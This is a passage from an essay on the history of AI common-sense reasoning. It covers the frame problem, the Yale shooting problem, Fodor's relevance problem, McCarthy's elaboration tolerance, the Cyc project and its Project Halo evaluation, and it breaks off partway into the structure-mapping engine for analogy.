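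McCarthy also wanted programs to be able to step outside a context whose assumptions no longer hold. People did this when they imagined weightlessness long before anyone had experienced it, although Jules Verne got the details wrong. McCarthy said that when and how a program should do this was "entirely an open subject".

### What an action leaves unchanged

Suppose a program has one rule about the effect of painting and another about the effect of moving. If someone paints a red chair blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, the program can't conclude that there is now a blue chair in the garden, because neither rule excludes a change of colour when a chair is moved. This is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The obvious remedy is to add statements that moving doesn't affect colour, painting doesn't affect position, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia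 of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* points out that M actions and N properties require almost M × N such statements. With 100 actions and 200 properties, that is nearly 20,000 statements, and each new action can require as many as 200 more.

A much shorter alternative is a default rule that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that it changed. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built R1) found in 1987 that simple versions of this rule go wrong. In their example, which became known as the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. Fred should die, but the rules also permit a story in which the gun becomes unloaded without explanation during the wait and Fred survives. Each story has one exception to the default: Fred stops being alive in the first, and the gun stops being loaded in the second. Neither set of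 exceptions contains the other, so circumscription does not favour the story in which Fred dies.

One repair, proposed by Yoav Shoham, is to prefer stories in which the exceptions happen as late as possible, so that the gun stays loaded through the wait. McCarthy (2003) says in *Elaboration Tolerance* that this works only when a program predicts forwards from the present, and that it doesn't allow for information about what happened later. Raymond Reiter published a different solution in 1991, which uses one statement for each property. For example, a chair is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action didn't paint it another colour. The statement doesn't mention moving, so moving the chair doesn't change its colour.

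The encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", which seems right for a domain whose actions are known. But Reiter's statement is correct only if someone has listed everything that can change a chair's colour, and the list above leaves out bleach, sunlight and dropping the chair in paint.

A harder problem is deciding which beliefs to update after an action when the program has a great many. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea. It has to update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the teapot or the temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Checking every belief after every movement would take far too long, so most programs update only the facts an action directly concerns. A robot that does this may still believe that the spoon is in the cupboard.

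The philosopher Jerry Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. The example shows that the default rule works only because people have already chosen an ontology with sensible properties for it to apply to.

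In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) calls the philosophical objections that go by this name "merely superficially related" to the original technical problem. A general program would still have to handle both.

### Finding what is relevant

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor held that some mental systems, such as vision, are modules that have access to only a limited range of information. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after a person has measured them. His main argument was that the general reasoning people use to form beliefs can't be restricted in this way. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy," he wrote, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other.

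Evidence from one field can help answer a question in another. Tree rings from about the year 775 contain a sudden jump in radioactive carbon, which many researchers attribute to an enormous solar storm. A program that kept its astronomy separate from its other knowledge could not use that evidence, however much it knew about the Sun. But if any belief might be relevant, the program needs a way to find the few that are, and Fodor regarded this problem as a fundamental barrier to explaining general reasoning as computation.

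Fast searching does not remove the difficulty. In the encyclopedia's example, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to realise that those are the things to look for. Writing rules about what is relevant in each context is not enough either. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a program would have to recognise the context first, and to do that it would need to know which features of the situation were relevant.

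Drew McDermott answered that people often miss relevant facts too. The participants who had memorised the fortress story but did not think to apply it to the tumour are a good example. Fodor replied that human limitations don't explain how people decide where to stop looking. That is a fair objection, but the problem looks easier if people also miss relevant facts, because a program could then be as general as a person without finding every relevant fact, as long as it guessed about as well as a person does.

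*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) addresses Fodor's difficulty as it applies to reasoning about what other people know and want. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that people have a specialised system for this reasoning. Yet in a detective story almost any fact can bear on whether a witness is lying, so it is hard to see how the system could be closed off from the rest of what a person knows.

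Chandra and colleagues' answer draws on domain-specific languages, which are small programming languages designed for one kind of task. SQL, for example, is a language for searching databases. People can use it to find the ten cheapest two-bedroom flats near a railway station, although SQL itself contains nothing about flats or stations. The programmer supplies those facts for the task at hand. Chandra and colleagues propose that the human system for understanding other minds works in a similar way, and they model it with a language called memo, whose basic terms include "knows", "wants" and "chooses". They borrow the philosopher Peter Carruthers's distinction between a module limited to one fixed set of outside facts and a module that accepts any facts, but only a few at a time. The second kind can still work quickly, and it can use facts from any subject, including botany.

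A general system still has to choose which facts to reason from. Chandra and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek v4, do this, and gave it memo's instruction manual. In one problem, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit Rachel, who studies somewhere in the University of California system. He looks up where she studies and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she is at Irvine. The language model listed the nine campuses and three ways to travel, and gave each combination a value, such as 5 for flying to Berkeley and −2 for flying to Irvine, which is a short drive away. It then wrote a program in memo that infers the campus from the ticket. The program has one adjustable constant, for how reliably Travis picks the best option. With the constant set to 1, the values imply a probability of about 27% for Berkeley and less than 0.1% for Irvine. When the question was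 whether Dartmouth or Yale is the faster drive from Boston, the language model wrote ordinary code instead of memo, since nobody's beliefs were involved.

This arrangement resembles Feigenbaum's "big switch", except that the switch also collects the facts the specialist needs. It shows convincingly that a specialised system can be sealed and still help with open-ended problems. It is much weaker as an explanation of how a system finds the relevant facts, because the language model does this and Chandra and colleagues do not say how. They describe the program as a proof of concept and report a few examples, with no success rate. The problem about Travis is also easier than a detective story because it has few irrelevant details.

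### Adding a fact without rebuilding the program

In the late 1950s, R. M. Friedberg tried to make a computer learn by changing its program at random and keeping the changes that helped. The computer learned to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy thought the method achieved so little because a small change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the text of a program. He thought it more often corresponds to a small change in beliefs, which was one of his reasons for storing beliefs as separate statements.

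He later used the term "elaboration tolerance" for the ability to take in new facts about a subject without starting again. His test case was the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which was also one of GPS's tasks. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they outnumber them on either bank. Saul Amarel found a very compact representation of the puzzle. The state 331 means that three missionaries, three cannibals and one boat are on the starting bank. If two cannibals row across, the state becomes 310, and the aim is to reach 000. There are only 32 states, some of them forbidden, and a student can easily write a program that finds the eleven crossings required.

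McCarthy then collected about 20 ways to change the puzzle by adding a sentence. These are some of them:

| Added sentence | What happens to the puzzle | Why the three digits can't represent it |
|---|---|---|
| There are four of each. | It has no solution. | The digits stop at 3. |
| There is one oar on each bank, and it takes two oars to carry two people. | A cannibal fetches the other oar, and the rest is as before. | There is no digit for oars. |
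| Only one missionary and one cannibal can row. | It still has a solution. | The digits count people without telling them apart. |
| Three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. | A cannibal can become a missionary. | The totals are supposed to stay the same. |
| There is a bridge. | Any number can cross, two at a time. | People move only by boat. |

A person understands each new puzzle after hearing one more sentence, whereas a programmer using Amarel's digits has to design a new representation. McCarthy's own logical version could handle some of the changes with extra statements, but others required him to edit existing ones. When he made one of the missionaries Jesus, who can walk on water, he had to rewrite the rule about how many people can cross at once. He called this "education by brain surgery", because it depends on knowing exactly how the rule is written. In 2003 he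 still did not know how to write a version that could accept even most of the changes.

Understanding a changed puzzle is different from solving it. McCarthy originally said that four missionaries and four cannibals can cross the river in a boat that holds three, but that five of each can't. Joohyung Lee showed that five of each can.

A general knowledge system needs default reasoning. McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of his 1980 paper on circumscription, describes giving the puzzle to someone who suggests crossing by a bridge upstream. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Nobody could rule out all such ideas in advance. A program that uses circumscription can assume that only what follows from the puzzle and common sense is relevant, and drop that assumption if someone mentions a bridge. McCarthy added that the assumption is a safe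 convention in a puzzle, but that someone crossing a real river could only conjecture that it holds. VanLehn's nine-year-old, Cathy, seems to have made the same kind of assumption about the river in her puzzle without any prompting.

### Enough knowledge to connect the concepts

All these methods need knowledge to work on. If a speaker knocks a glass of water off a podium, everyone in the room knows that the glass will break and that the water won't splash ten feet. McCarthy pointed out in *Common Sense Knowledge* that they don't calculate this from the equations of fluid flow. Most don't know the equations, and nobody could solve them in time to jump out of the way.

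Patrick Hayes proposed writing down knowledge of this kind in *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979). He wanted researchers to move beyond toy problems about blocks on tables and formalise a large part of what people know about everyday objects, including their shapes, how they move, and what liquids do. He also wanted many facts for each concept, because a few facts don't determine what a symbol means. Suppose a theory of stacking contains just two rules: if x is on y, then x is above y; and if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. Both remain true if "on" means "is a child of" and "above" means "is a descendant of". This family interpretation is much harder to sustain if the theory also says that an object falls when nothing holds it up, and that a heavy object can crush what it rests on.

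Hayes began with liquids, which are hard to represent because they merge, divide and have no shape of their own. A river remains the same river although its water is always changing, so he distinguished the body of liquid in a place from a particular quantity of liquid. He also described events as "histories", which are bounded pieces of space and time. Histories can affect each other only where they meet, so painting a chair indoors can't disturb a cup in the garden. This fact about the physical world removes part of the frame problem. He thought researchers should write down much of this knowledge before writing programs, because the need to get something running had kept earlier work small.

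Drew McDermott had sympathised with this plan, but in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) he argued that it had made little progress and was unlikely to make much more. The plan assumed that a large part of thinking is deduction, or close to it, which he had come to believe was false. A program can deduce that a crash will be loud from McCarthy's fact that colliding objects make a noise. But someone who hears a bang and concludes that two cars have collided is choosing the best explanation, since many other things go bang, and logic alone doesn't determine which explanation is best. Default reasoning was supposed to extend logic to cases like these, but the story about Fred had shown how easily it could go wrong.

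McDermott's argument is stronger against deduction as a general method than against writing facts down. A program that looks for explanations still needs the fact that collisions are noisy. But he also doubted that anyone could tell which facts to write down without a program to use them, which is a serious objection to Hayes's plan. The builders of R1, for example, learned what their program lacked by watching it make mistakes.

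### Requirements for a general system

Hand-written knowledge bases, analogy programs and language models store knowledge in very different ways, so the fairest requirements concern what a system can do. People don't meet all of these perfectly either. A general system should be able to:

1. Reason about things that nobody has listed, such as the bacteria in a jar.
2. Draw the normal conclusion, and withdraw only what an exception affects, so that a penguin keeps its feathers.
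3. Keep apart facts that hold in different contexts, and carry a fact from one context to another when it applies there.
4. Work out what an action changes, including the spoon in the cup, without reconsidering everything else.
5. Find relevant facts in an unexpected subject without a hint.
6. Take in a new fact, such as the bridge, without a person rewriting the old ones.
7. Know enough about ordinary things to predict, plan and explain, and not only to deduce.

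## Writing general knowledge down by hand

Researchers in the 1980s had several notations for common sense but had written very little of it in them. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc (from "encyclopedia") to enter ordinary knowledge into a computer one statement at a time. He began at MCC, a research consortium of American computer companies in Texas, and moved the project to a new company, Cycorp, in 1995. Work continued for about forty years, so Cyc is the closest thing to a full-scale trial of hand-written general knowledge.

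### The Breadth Hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum set out the idea behind the project in 1987. They used their Knowledge Principle to explain why expert systems worked and their Breadth Hypothesis to explain why these systems failed so abruptly outside their domains. The Breadth Hypothesis holds that intelligent performance often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge, drawing analogies to specific knowledge from distant domains, or both.

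Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of an engineer looking for the fault in an unfamiliar circuit. She can use her general knowledge of electronics, her experience of the same manufacturer's other products and the handbook data on the components. If that isn't enough, she can think of the current as water and look for leaks, or switch the device off and on, or hit it, as people do with machines in general. She might also remember the last few times her car broke down. Lenat and Feigenbaum add that she could draw on a failed love affair or a broken arm, though they don't explain how either would help.

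The analogies mattered to the plan because they could make any knowledge general. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a doctor who has run out of ideas and starts to think of treatment as a war, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. A program with this mapping might also have a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy. If it found no medical counterpart to that rule, it could suggest creating one and make most of the substitutions itself.

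Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that analogies work because similar things often have similar causes, so a few visible similarities are a sign that there may be more. Analogies would be less useful in a world with only a couple of kinds of cause, or a vast number of them.

They had no method for finding the right analogy among a million possibilities. They planned to wait until a large program was finding distant analogies by slow searches, and then study how people avoid most of the searching. This postponed the same problem that most people had failed to solve when they read about the fortress and then tried to cure the tumour.

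### The evidence in 1987

Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for the importance of broad knowledge than for that of specialised knowledge, so they called their claim about breadth a hypothesis rather than a principle.

Most of Lenat and Feigenbaum's evidence came from language. "Pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the ink is in the pen". Grammar doesn't help a program tell the two meanings apart, but knowing the usual sizes of boxes and pens does. Researchers could give a program the facts it needed for any one text, but the next text would require more. Lenat and Feigenbaum also found metaphors in almost every phrase of the opening of a newspaper story about a "legal battle" in which a court had pushed an oil company "to the brink" of bankruptcy.

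John McCarthy, commenting on a draft, doubted that metaphors were the main difficulty. He pointed out that a metaphor is often hard to distinguish from an old word that has acquired a technical meaning. For example, the same newspaper story mentions posting a bond, a phrase a lawyer can understand without thinking about posts.

The other evidence was that Lenat's learning programs, AM and Eurisko, had stalled, but a lack of knowledge was not the only possible explanation. In *Cyc*, a 2025 critical history of the project, Liu recounts that Lenat and John Seely Brown had traced much of AM's success to its programming language, Lisp. A small change to a mathematical function written in Lisp often produces another interesting function, while a small change to a rule of thumb usually produces nonsense. Lenat gave Eurisko a language better suited to rules of thumb, but it still stalled. This made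 a lack of knowledge a more plausible cause but hardly proved it.

The examples from language are good evidence that understanding ordinary text takes a great deal of general knowledge. They are less relevant to unexpected situations, which were the reason for proposing the hypothesis, since a box in a pen is not unexpected. The evidence for analogies to distant domains was even weaker. Lenat and colleagues had cited Thomas Edison, whose motion picture camera at first looked like his phonograph, but an inventor adapting one of his own machines is not drawing on a very distant domain.

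### Writing down what everyone knows

The first plan, as Liu describes it, was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds and then produce the other 30,000 or so mostly by copying and editing. The team soon concluded that the more important knowledge was what an article's writer assumed the reader already had. For example, a reader told that a furnace consumes coke to turn ore into metal can infer that the coke and the ore are worth less than the metal. The team would write this down and then generalise it to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than their inputs. They also looked at the events that readers fill in between sentences, and asked what questions anyone should be able to answer after reading the article.

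Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives some of the resulting statements:

- People can't eat while they are asleep.
- Other people's noses are usually visible, but their hearts aren't.
- Nobody can remember an event that is still in the future.
- Cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives two lumps, but cutting a table in half doesn't give two tables.

Lenat's team wanted only the facts about water that encyclopedia writers take for granted, rather than the deep theory of liquids that Patrick Hayes had wanted. The team expected these facts to be close to what everyone knows and needs to know. Working from an encyclopedia partly answered Drew McDermott's complaint that nobody could tell which facts to write down without a program to use them, because it provides a long list of texts to understand, and somebody can check whether the program has the facts it needs for each one.

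A well-chosen general rule could replace a great many specific ones. Cyc had about a thousand occupations by 1995, and stating separately that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers and so on would have taken about a million rules. The team instead entered about a thousand rules such as "surgeons are doctors", and one general rule that two occupations are probably unrelated unless one is a kind of the other. McCarthy had used the same trick in the 1950s to avoid storing every possible drive between two places in a county.

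Gaps in the hand-written knowledge were hard to predict. Liu repeats a story in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. The team had entered that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but had not thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

### From frames to logic

Cyc at first stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is a record about one concept, with named slots for its properties. The frame for irrigation, for example, had a slot for what is transported (water), one for the recipient (plants) and one for what this helps the recipient do (grow). The frame for teaching had students and learning in the last two of these slots, so a program that compared the two frames could find the analogy.

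Using slots forced the team to be precise about meaning. Lenat and colleagues found six things that an article might mean by saying that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings, and they gave each meaning its own kind of slot. For example, the wings might be small compared with a metre rule, with the wings of most water birds or with other parts of a grebe. The article meant that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than a typical water bird's are.

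Other statements didn't fit into slots. A slot connects a concept to a value, which is awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" because that relates three cities. Slots were also awkward for beliefs about what somebody else wanted and for statements about other statements, such as a note that an expert entered most of the rules about meningitis in 1975. The team therefore moved to CycL, a language based on first-order logic with some extensions.

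McCarthy had raised a similar problem in his comments on the 1987 draft. He imagined a program with one frame about horses and another about children's birthday parties. If somebody suggests hiring a horse for a party, the program has to work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, whether the others should watch while each child has a turn, and what to do about children who are frightened. This requires facts from both frames, and McCarthy thought that combining them clearly required logic or something equivalent. He added that Lenat and Feigenbaum probably had some doctrine about this, but it wasn't in the paper.

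A short example shows what rules in CycL are for. Lenat and Feigenbaum considered two sentences, one reporting that Napoleon died on St Helena and the next that Wellington was saddened. They thought that a program that understood these should be able to answer whether Wellington heard of the death and whether he outlived Napoleon. One rule that would help, in a simplified version of CycL, is

(implies (saddenedBy ?PERSON ?EVENT) (knowsOf ?PERSON ?EVENT))

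The words with question marks are variables, so the rule means that if an event saddens a person, that person knows of the event. With a few more rules of this kind, the reasoning could go as follows:

1. The second sentence comes straight after the first, so Napoleon's death is probably what saddened Wellington.
2. By the rule above, Wellington knew of the death.
3. People learn that something has happened only after it happens, so Wellington learned of the death after Napoleon died.
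4. A person has to be alive to learn anything, so Wellington outlived Napoleon.

The link between the two sentences is only a default. A program should drop the link if it then reads that Wellington's dog had died that morning.

### Contexts and methods of reasoning

Almost every statement in Cyc has exceptions. For example, the rule that people can see someone's nose but not their heart fails in the dark and during surgery. The team therefore put each statement into one or more contexts, called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. One microtheory might assume healthy, sighted adults and enough light, while another might cover camping trips or a story about vampires. Cyc can hold several incompatible theories of time, as long as each stays in its own microtheory. Microtheories follow the same general idea as McCarthy's logic of contexts.

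The contexts became hard to manage. A later version of Cyc for researchers had more than 20,000 of them, some nested 50 levels deep. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, whom Liu quotes, found in 2010 that a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to decide which context a new statement belonged in.

Cyc also dropped numerical certainty factors like those in the medical program MYCIN. If dozens of people had to invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, they would constantly be adjusting the fifth decimal place to make one rule outrank another. Cyc instead treats statements as true by default, and it collects and compares arguments for and against a conclusion.

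Reasoning with so many statements turned out to be slow. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram recalls that Lenat at first seemed to think the main problem was how to search for correct inferences. CycL is far too expressive for any procedure to find every valid conclusion quickly, and Lenat writes that the team eventually gave up completeness for expressiveness and efficiency.

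The team added inference procedures to Cyc that each solve one kind of problem quickly. Cyc had two of them in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The procedures post their results in a shared workspace, where other procedures can use them. When Cyc ran out of time on a problem, the staff asked a human expert how to solve it quickly and added the expert's shortcut to the system. The team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. According to Liu, they had noticed by 2007 that Cyc ran faster without it, and they switched it off altogether in 2010.

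The most ambitious store of general knowledge ever written came to depend on 1,100 specialised procedures. This is awkward because the project's founder had argued that intelligence requires no sophisticated new way of controlling reasoning. Lenat and Feigenbaum could reply that they had always counted methods as a kind of knowledge, but if their claim is compatible with so many special procedures, it is hard to know what would count against it.

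### The plan and the outcome

Lenat and Feigenbaum gave three estimates in support of their figure of about a million entries, or frames:

- The Cyc team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames per article, which gives 900,000.
- The builders of the Japanese electronic dictionary allowed one frame for each of 200,000 words in each of a few languages. This gives a million for five languages.
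- Marvin Minsky assumed that people add four entries an hour to long-term memory from birth to adulthood. Over 200,000 hours this gives 800,000.

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. A dog is presumably the same concept in all five languages, so the Japanese figure may count many concepts several times. Minsky's total is correct only if people learn at the same rate while asleep, because 21 years contain only about 184,000 hours. Counting 16 waking hours a day reduces the total to about half a million. Each estimate also depends on a guess about how much goes into one frame. Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted that the only way to find out was to build the knowledge base and see how big it got.

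They thought a program might need only 20% to 50% of the million. After that, it would learn faster by reading than people could teach it by hand, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would make discoveries of its own.

| | Plan in 1987 | Lenat's report in 1995 | Liu's count in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 1 million frames | About 100,000 concepts and 1 million hand-written statements | About 30 million statements |
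| Work | About 200 person-years | About 100 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | Not given | About $200 million |
| Learning by reading | After about a decade | Getting close | Had not taken off |

The sizes are not directly comparable, since one frame can hold many statements, but the costs are comparable and came to about four times the plan. The team also had to start again partway through, with a big rewrite of Cyc around 1990, six years after it began. In his comments on the draft, McCarthy had asked whether knowledge bases would all need rewriting every five years.

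Lenat repeatedly postponed the date when he expected Cyc's learning to take off. Liu traces forecasts that this would happen in 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts, and a later one that Cyc would match a typical person by 2007, with 100 million. In 2016 Lenat described Cyc as more or less done. If Cyc's learning by reading had taken off, new statements should have become much cheaper to add. Liu estimates that the cost of each one fell about sevenfold after 2015, but suggests that this may be because Cycorp was by then mostly entering the rules of particular businesses, which were already written down.

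Cyc's weak point was reading. Lenat's team reported in 1994 that it could parse about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006, a later system that translated English into CycL got about half its sentences right. The tests were different, so these results don't show that Cyc got worse, but a program that misreads half its sentences can't be trusted to learn from text unsupervised. As late as 2023, people at Cycorp checked every general rule before it went into the knowledge base.

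### A chemistry exam

Outsiders have rarely been able to test Cyc. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to this kind of research, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. The best evidence is from Project Halo, which Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began in 2002.

Vulcan gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. One team was from Cycorp. Ontoprise's team started with an empty knowledge base, and the third team, led by the research institute SRI International, used a small library of general concepts. The systems then took an exam of 100 new questions in the style of Advanced Placement chemistry, a course that American students take for college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their own formal languages, so the systems did not have to read English. Three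 chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations.

| | Cycorp | Ontoprise | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | Very large | None | Small general library |
| Who encoded the chemistry | Knowledge engineers | Knowledge engineers | Knowledge engineers and four chemists |
| Correct on multiple choice | Just over 50% | About 70% | About 70% |
| Time for the exam | Over 12 hours | About 2 hours | About 5 hours |
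| Time after improvements | About 27 hours | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |

All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the professors gave each system more than 40% for correctness, which is roughly a 3 on the exam's five-point scale. The average student gets 2.82. Overall, SRI scored slightly higher than Ontoprise, which scored slightly higher than Cycorp.

Cycorp's system lost some marks for reasons that had little to do with chemistry. When it couldn't prove an answer in the multiple-choice section, it tried to rule out the wrong ones, and sometimes returned two letters and got no marks. In the section with mostly numerical questions, it scored slightly higher than the other systems. The professors rarely found errors in its explanations, but they found the explanations exhausting, as some ran to more than 16 pages.

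All three systems failed an exam question on the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. The first is the number of oxygen atoms in one molecule, and the second is the number of molecules. The systems had the necessary facts but no method for comparing the two uses.

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others, but it gave the team no measurable advantage, even in a section that Vulcan had designed partly to require common sense, where SRI did best. The result is only modest evidence against the Breadth Hypothesis. Lenat and Feigenbaum had always held that performance depends mostly on special knowledge, which is mainly what a chemistry exam tests, and this exam included no unexpected situations such as a flooded laboratory.

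The result counts more heavily against Lenat and colleagues' argument that a broad knowledge base would make new knowledge much easier to add, since each new piece would connect to things already there. Ontoprise started without such a base and did at least as well in the same four months. Each team's work cost on the order of $10,000 per page, or about $700,000 for the 70 pages, and starting with Cyc did not obviously save money.

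### Cyc at work

Cyc's commercial uses were mostly in searching and combining data. A prototype that Lenat described in 1995 looked for nonsense in personnel records, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. Common sense suits this task because a programmer writing individual checks would have to think of each kind of mistake in advance.

In the 2000s Cycorp built a database on terrorism for the American government. It also worked with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, on finding patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a kind of heart surgery). Cyc offered possible interpretations of parts of the request, and the doctors picked the ones they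 meant. Cyc was then meant to return the matching patients and explain why it chose each one.

The clinic project is the best evidence that Cyc's knowledge was reusable. According to Liu, Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required about 120,000 new statements, or 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the statements Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had been there already. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the old statements were common sense and how many were medicine, or whether a system built only for the clinic would have done worse. Liu cites former employees who suspected that some of Cycorp's clients would have been better off with systems built only for their needs, but these were comments in an online forum and so are weak evidence.

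### Smith's objections

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, criticised the theory behind the project in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a response to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He objected that they relied too heavily on knowledge that people can state explicitly, neglected how meaning depends on context, and had no theory of what makes a symbol mean anything.

The objection about explicit knowledge is easiest to see with skills. Someone who can ride a bicycle may be unable to explain how. Lenat and Feigenbaum had conceded that their approach might not suit perception and movement, and proposed describing these activities in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people who do them. That is a reasonable answer for a program that reads about cyclists, but it is less convincing for knowledge that affects how people think and that nobody has managed to put into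 words.

Cyc's builders changed it most in how it handles context. The meaning of "it's late" depends on who says it and when, and the early frames did not account for this. By 1995 Cyc had contexts in which words like "now" and "he" have a definite meaning, including temporary contexts for a single point in a conversation. This answers much of the objection, but Smith also doubted that any representation could include everything its own meaning depends on. In Cyc, a person or a rule still has to specify the assumptions that define a context.

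Lenat never provided a theory of meaning and didn't think he needed one. He and Feigenbaum regarded early attempts at formal theories as a distraction, and in 1995 he wrote that the team had collected small theories that covered the common cases instead of looking for general solutions to problems that had troubled philosophers for four millennia. This is a fair defence of a tool for cleaning up personnel records, but a weaker one of a project meant to produce a program with human breadth and depth of knowledge. It leaves open whether the program's symbols are about anything, or whether only the staff who read them know what they mean.

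### Joining Cyc to language models

In 2023, the year he died, Lenat wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They compared Cyc with language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. They considered the models fluent and knowledgeable but unreliable when an answer takes several steps of reasoning. Cyc can show every step but is slow to build and poor at ordinary English.

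Lenat and Marcus proposed several ways to combine Cyc with language models. A language model could generate candidate statements for Cyc, which people or Cyc itself would check. Cyc could check a model's answers against its knowledge base, or produce large numbers of true sentences for a model to learn from, including obvious ones that people seldom write. It could also supply a chain of reasoning for an answer, so that a user could see where the answer came from. The paper reported no test of a combined system.

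Liu points out that the plan had changed a lot. Lenat had argued for decades that a program couldn't learn to read without a large store of hand-written common sense. But he and Marcus now acknowledged that language models, which started with no such store, often understood English better than Cyc did. As of 2025, Liu had found no sign that Cyc had begun to learn on its own.

### Which of the claims failed

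Lenat and Feigenbaum ended their 1987 paper with a list of claims in order of confidence. Their second claim was that programs need both general and wide-ranging knowledge to cope with new situations. Further down, they claimed that hand-coding was the fastest way to get knowledge into a program in the 1980s, and below that, that a large knowledge base would let programs acquire knowledge by reading instead. Their last claim was that each of these two phases would take about a decade.

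The timetable was wrong, and the expectation that reading would take over from hand-coding also appears wrong, since this had not happened after 30 million statements. Language models have learned to read without a hand-built foundation, which makes it hard to believe that one was necessary, although Cyc may have needed more knowledge or better knowledge. Lenat may still have been right that hand-coding was the best option in 1984, because the computers and digital text that language models depend on did not yet exist.

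This work left the Breadth Hypothesis mostly untested. The hypothesis is about what a program needs to know, whether people write that knowledge down by hand or the program gets it from books. Cyc could have failed because broad knowledge matters less than expected, but its builders also had trouble getting it to read English, choose contexts and find relevant statements in time. The Halo exam compared three systems that differed in nearly everything, including whether a chemist had helped. A better experiment would have given Cyc the same unexpected problems with and without its general knowledge.

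## Programs that make analogies and change their own representations

Cyc's builders expected a large store of knowledge to make distant analogies possible, but they had no good method for finding the right analogy. Other researchers started with analogies, building programs that had very little knowledge and trying to make them use it flexibly.

### The structure-mapping engine

The psychologist Dedre Gentner, who had studied how people picture electric current, proposed in 1983 that analogies depend on how things are related and hardly at all on what they look like. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, describe a program based on her theory, usually known as SME. Their main example compares water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a smaller vial with heat flowing along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The user gives SME a description of each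 in a form of logic:

| Water | Heat |
|---|---|
| The pressure in the beaker is greater than in the vial. | The temperature of the coffee is greater than that of the ice cube. |
| Water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe. | Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through the bar. |
| The difference in pressure causes the flow. | – |
| The diameter of the beaker is greater than that of the vial. | – |
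| Water is a liquid and has a flat top. | Coffee is a liquid and has a flat top. |

SME then works in four steps:

1. It looks for local matches. Two relations can match only if they have the same name, so "flows" matches "flows", and the one "greater than" in the heat description matches both of those in the water description. SME then pairs whatever fills the same position in two matching relations. Temperature can therefore pair with pressure or with diameter, and coffee with the beaker. Coffee can also pair with water, because both are liquids. This step produces 14 local matches.
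2. It combines the matches into the largest groups that are consistent. Nothing in a group can have two partners, so a group that pairs coffee with the beaker can't also pair it with water. If two relations are in a group, the things they relate must be paired in it too.
3. It looks for candidate inferences. These come from statements about water that connect to a group but have no counterpart in the heat description. The statement about what causes the flow is one of these, so SME replaces pressure with temperature, water with heat and so on, and suggests that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.
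4. It scores each group.

| What the group is based on | Objects paired | Score | Candidate inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and flow | Beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar | 5.99 | The temperature difference causes the flow |
| Diameter | Beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube | 3.94 | None |
| Appearance | Water–coffee | 2.44 | None |

The scores favour connected relations because each match passes 80% of its own weight down to the matches that depend on it. The match between the two flows has a weight of 0.79, so it gives 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.63 to the pairing of water with heat. The pairing of the beaker with coffee gets the same 0.63, plus 0.57 from the pressure match and 0.57 from the diameter match. SME combines these with the formula MYCIN used for certainty factors, *a* + *b*(1 − *a*):

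0.63 + 0.57 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.84

0.84 + 0.57 × (1 − 0.84) = 0.93

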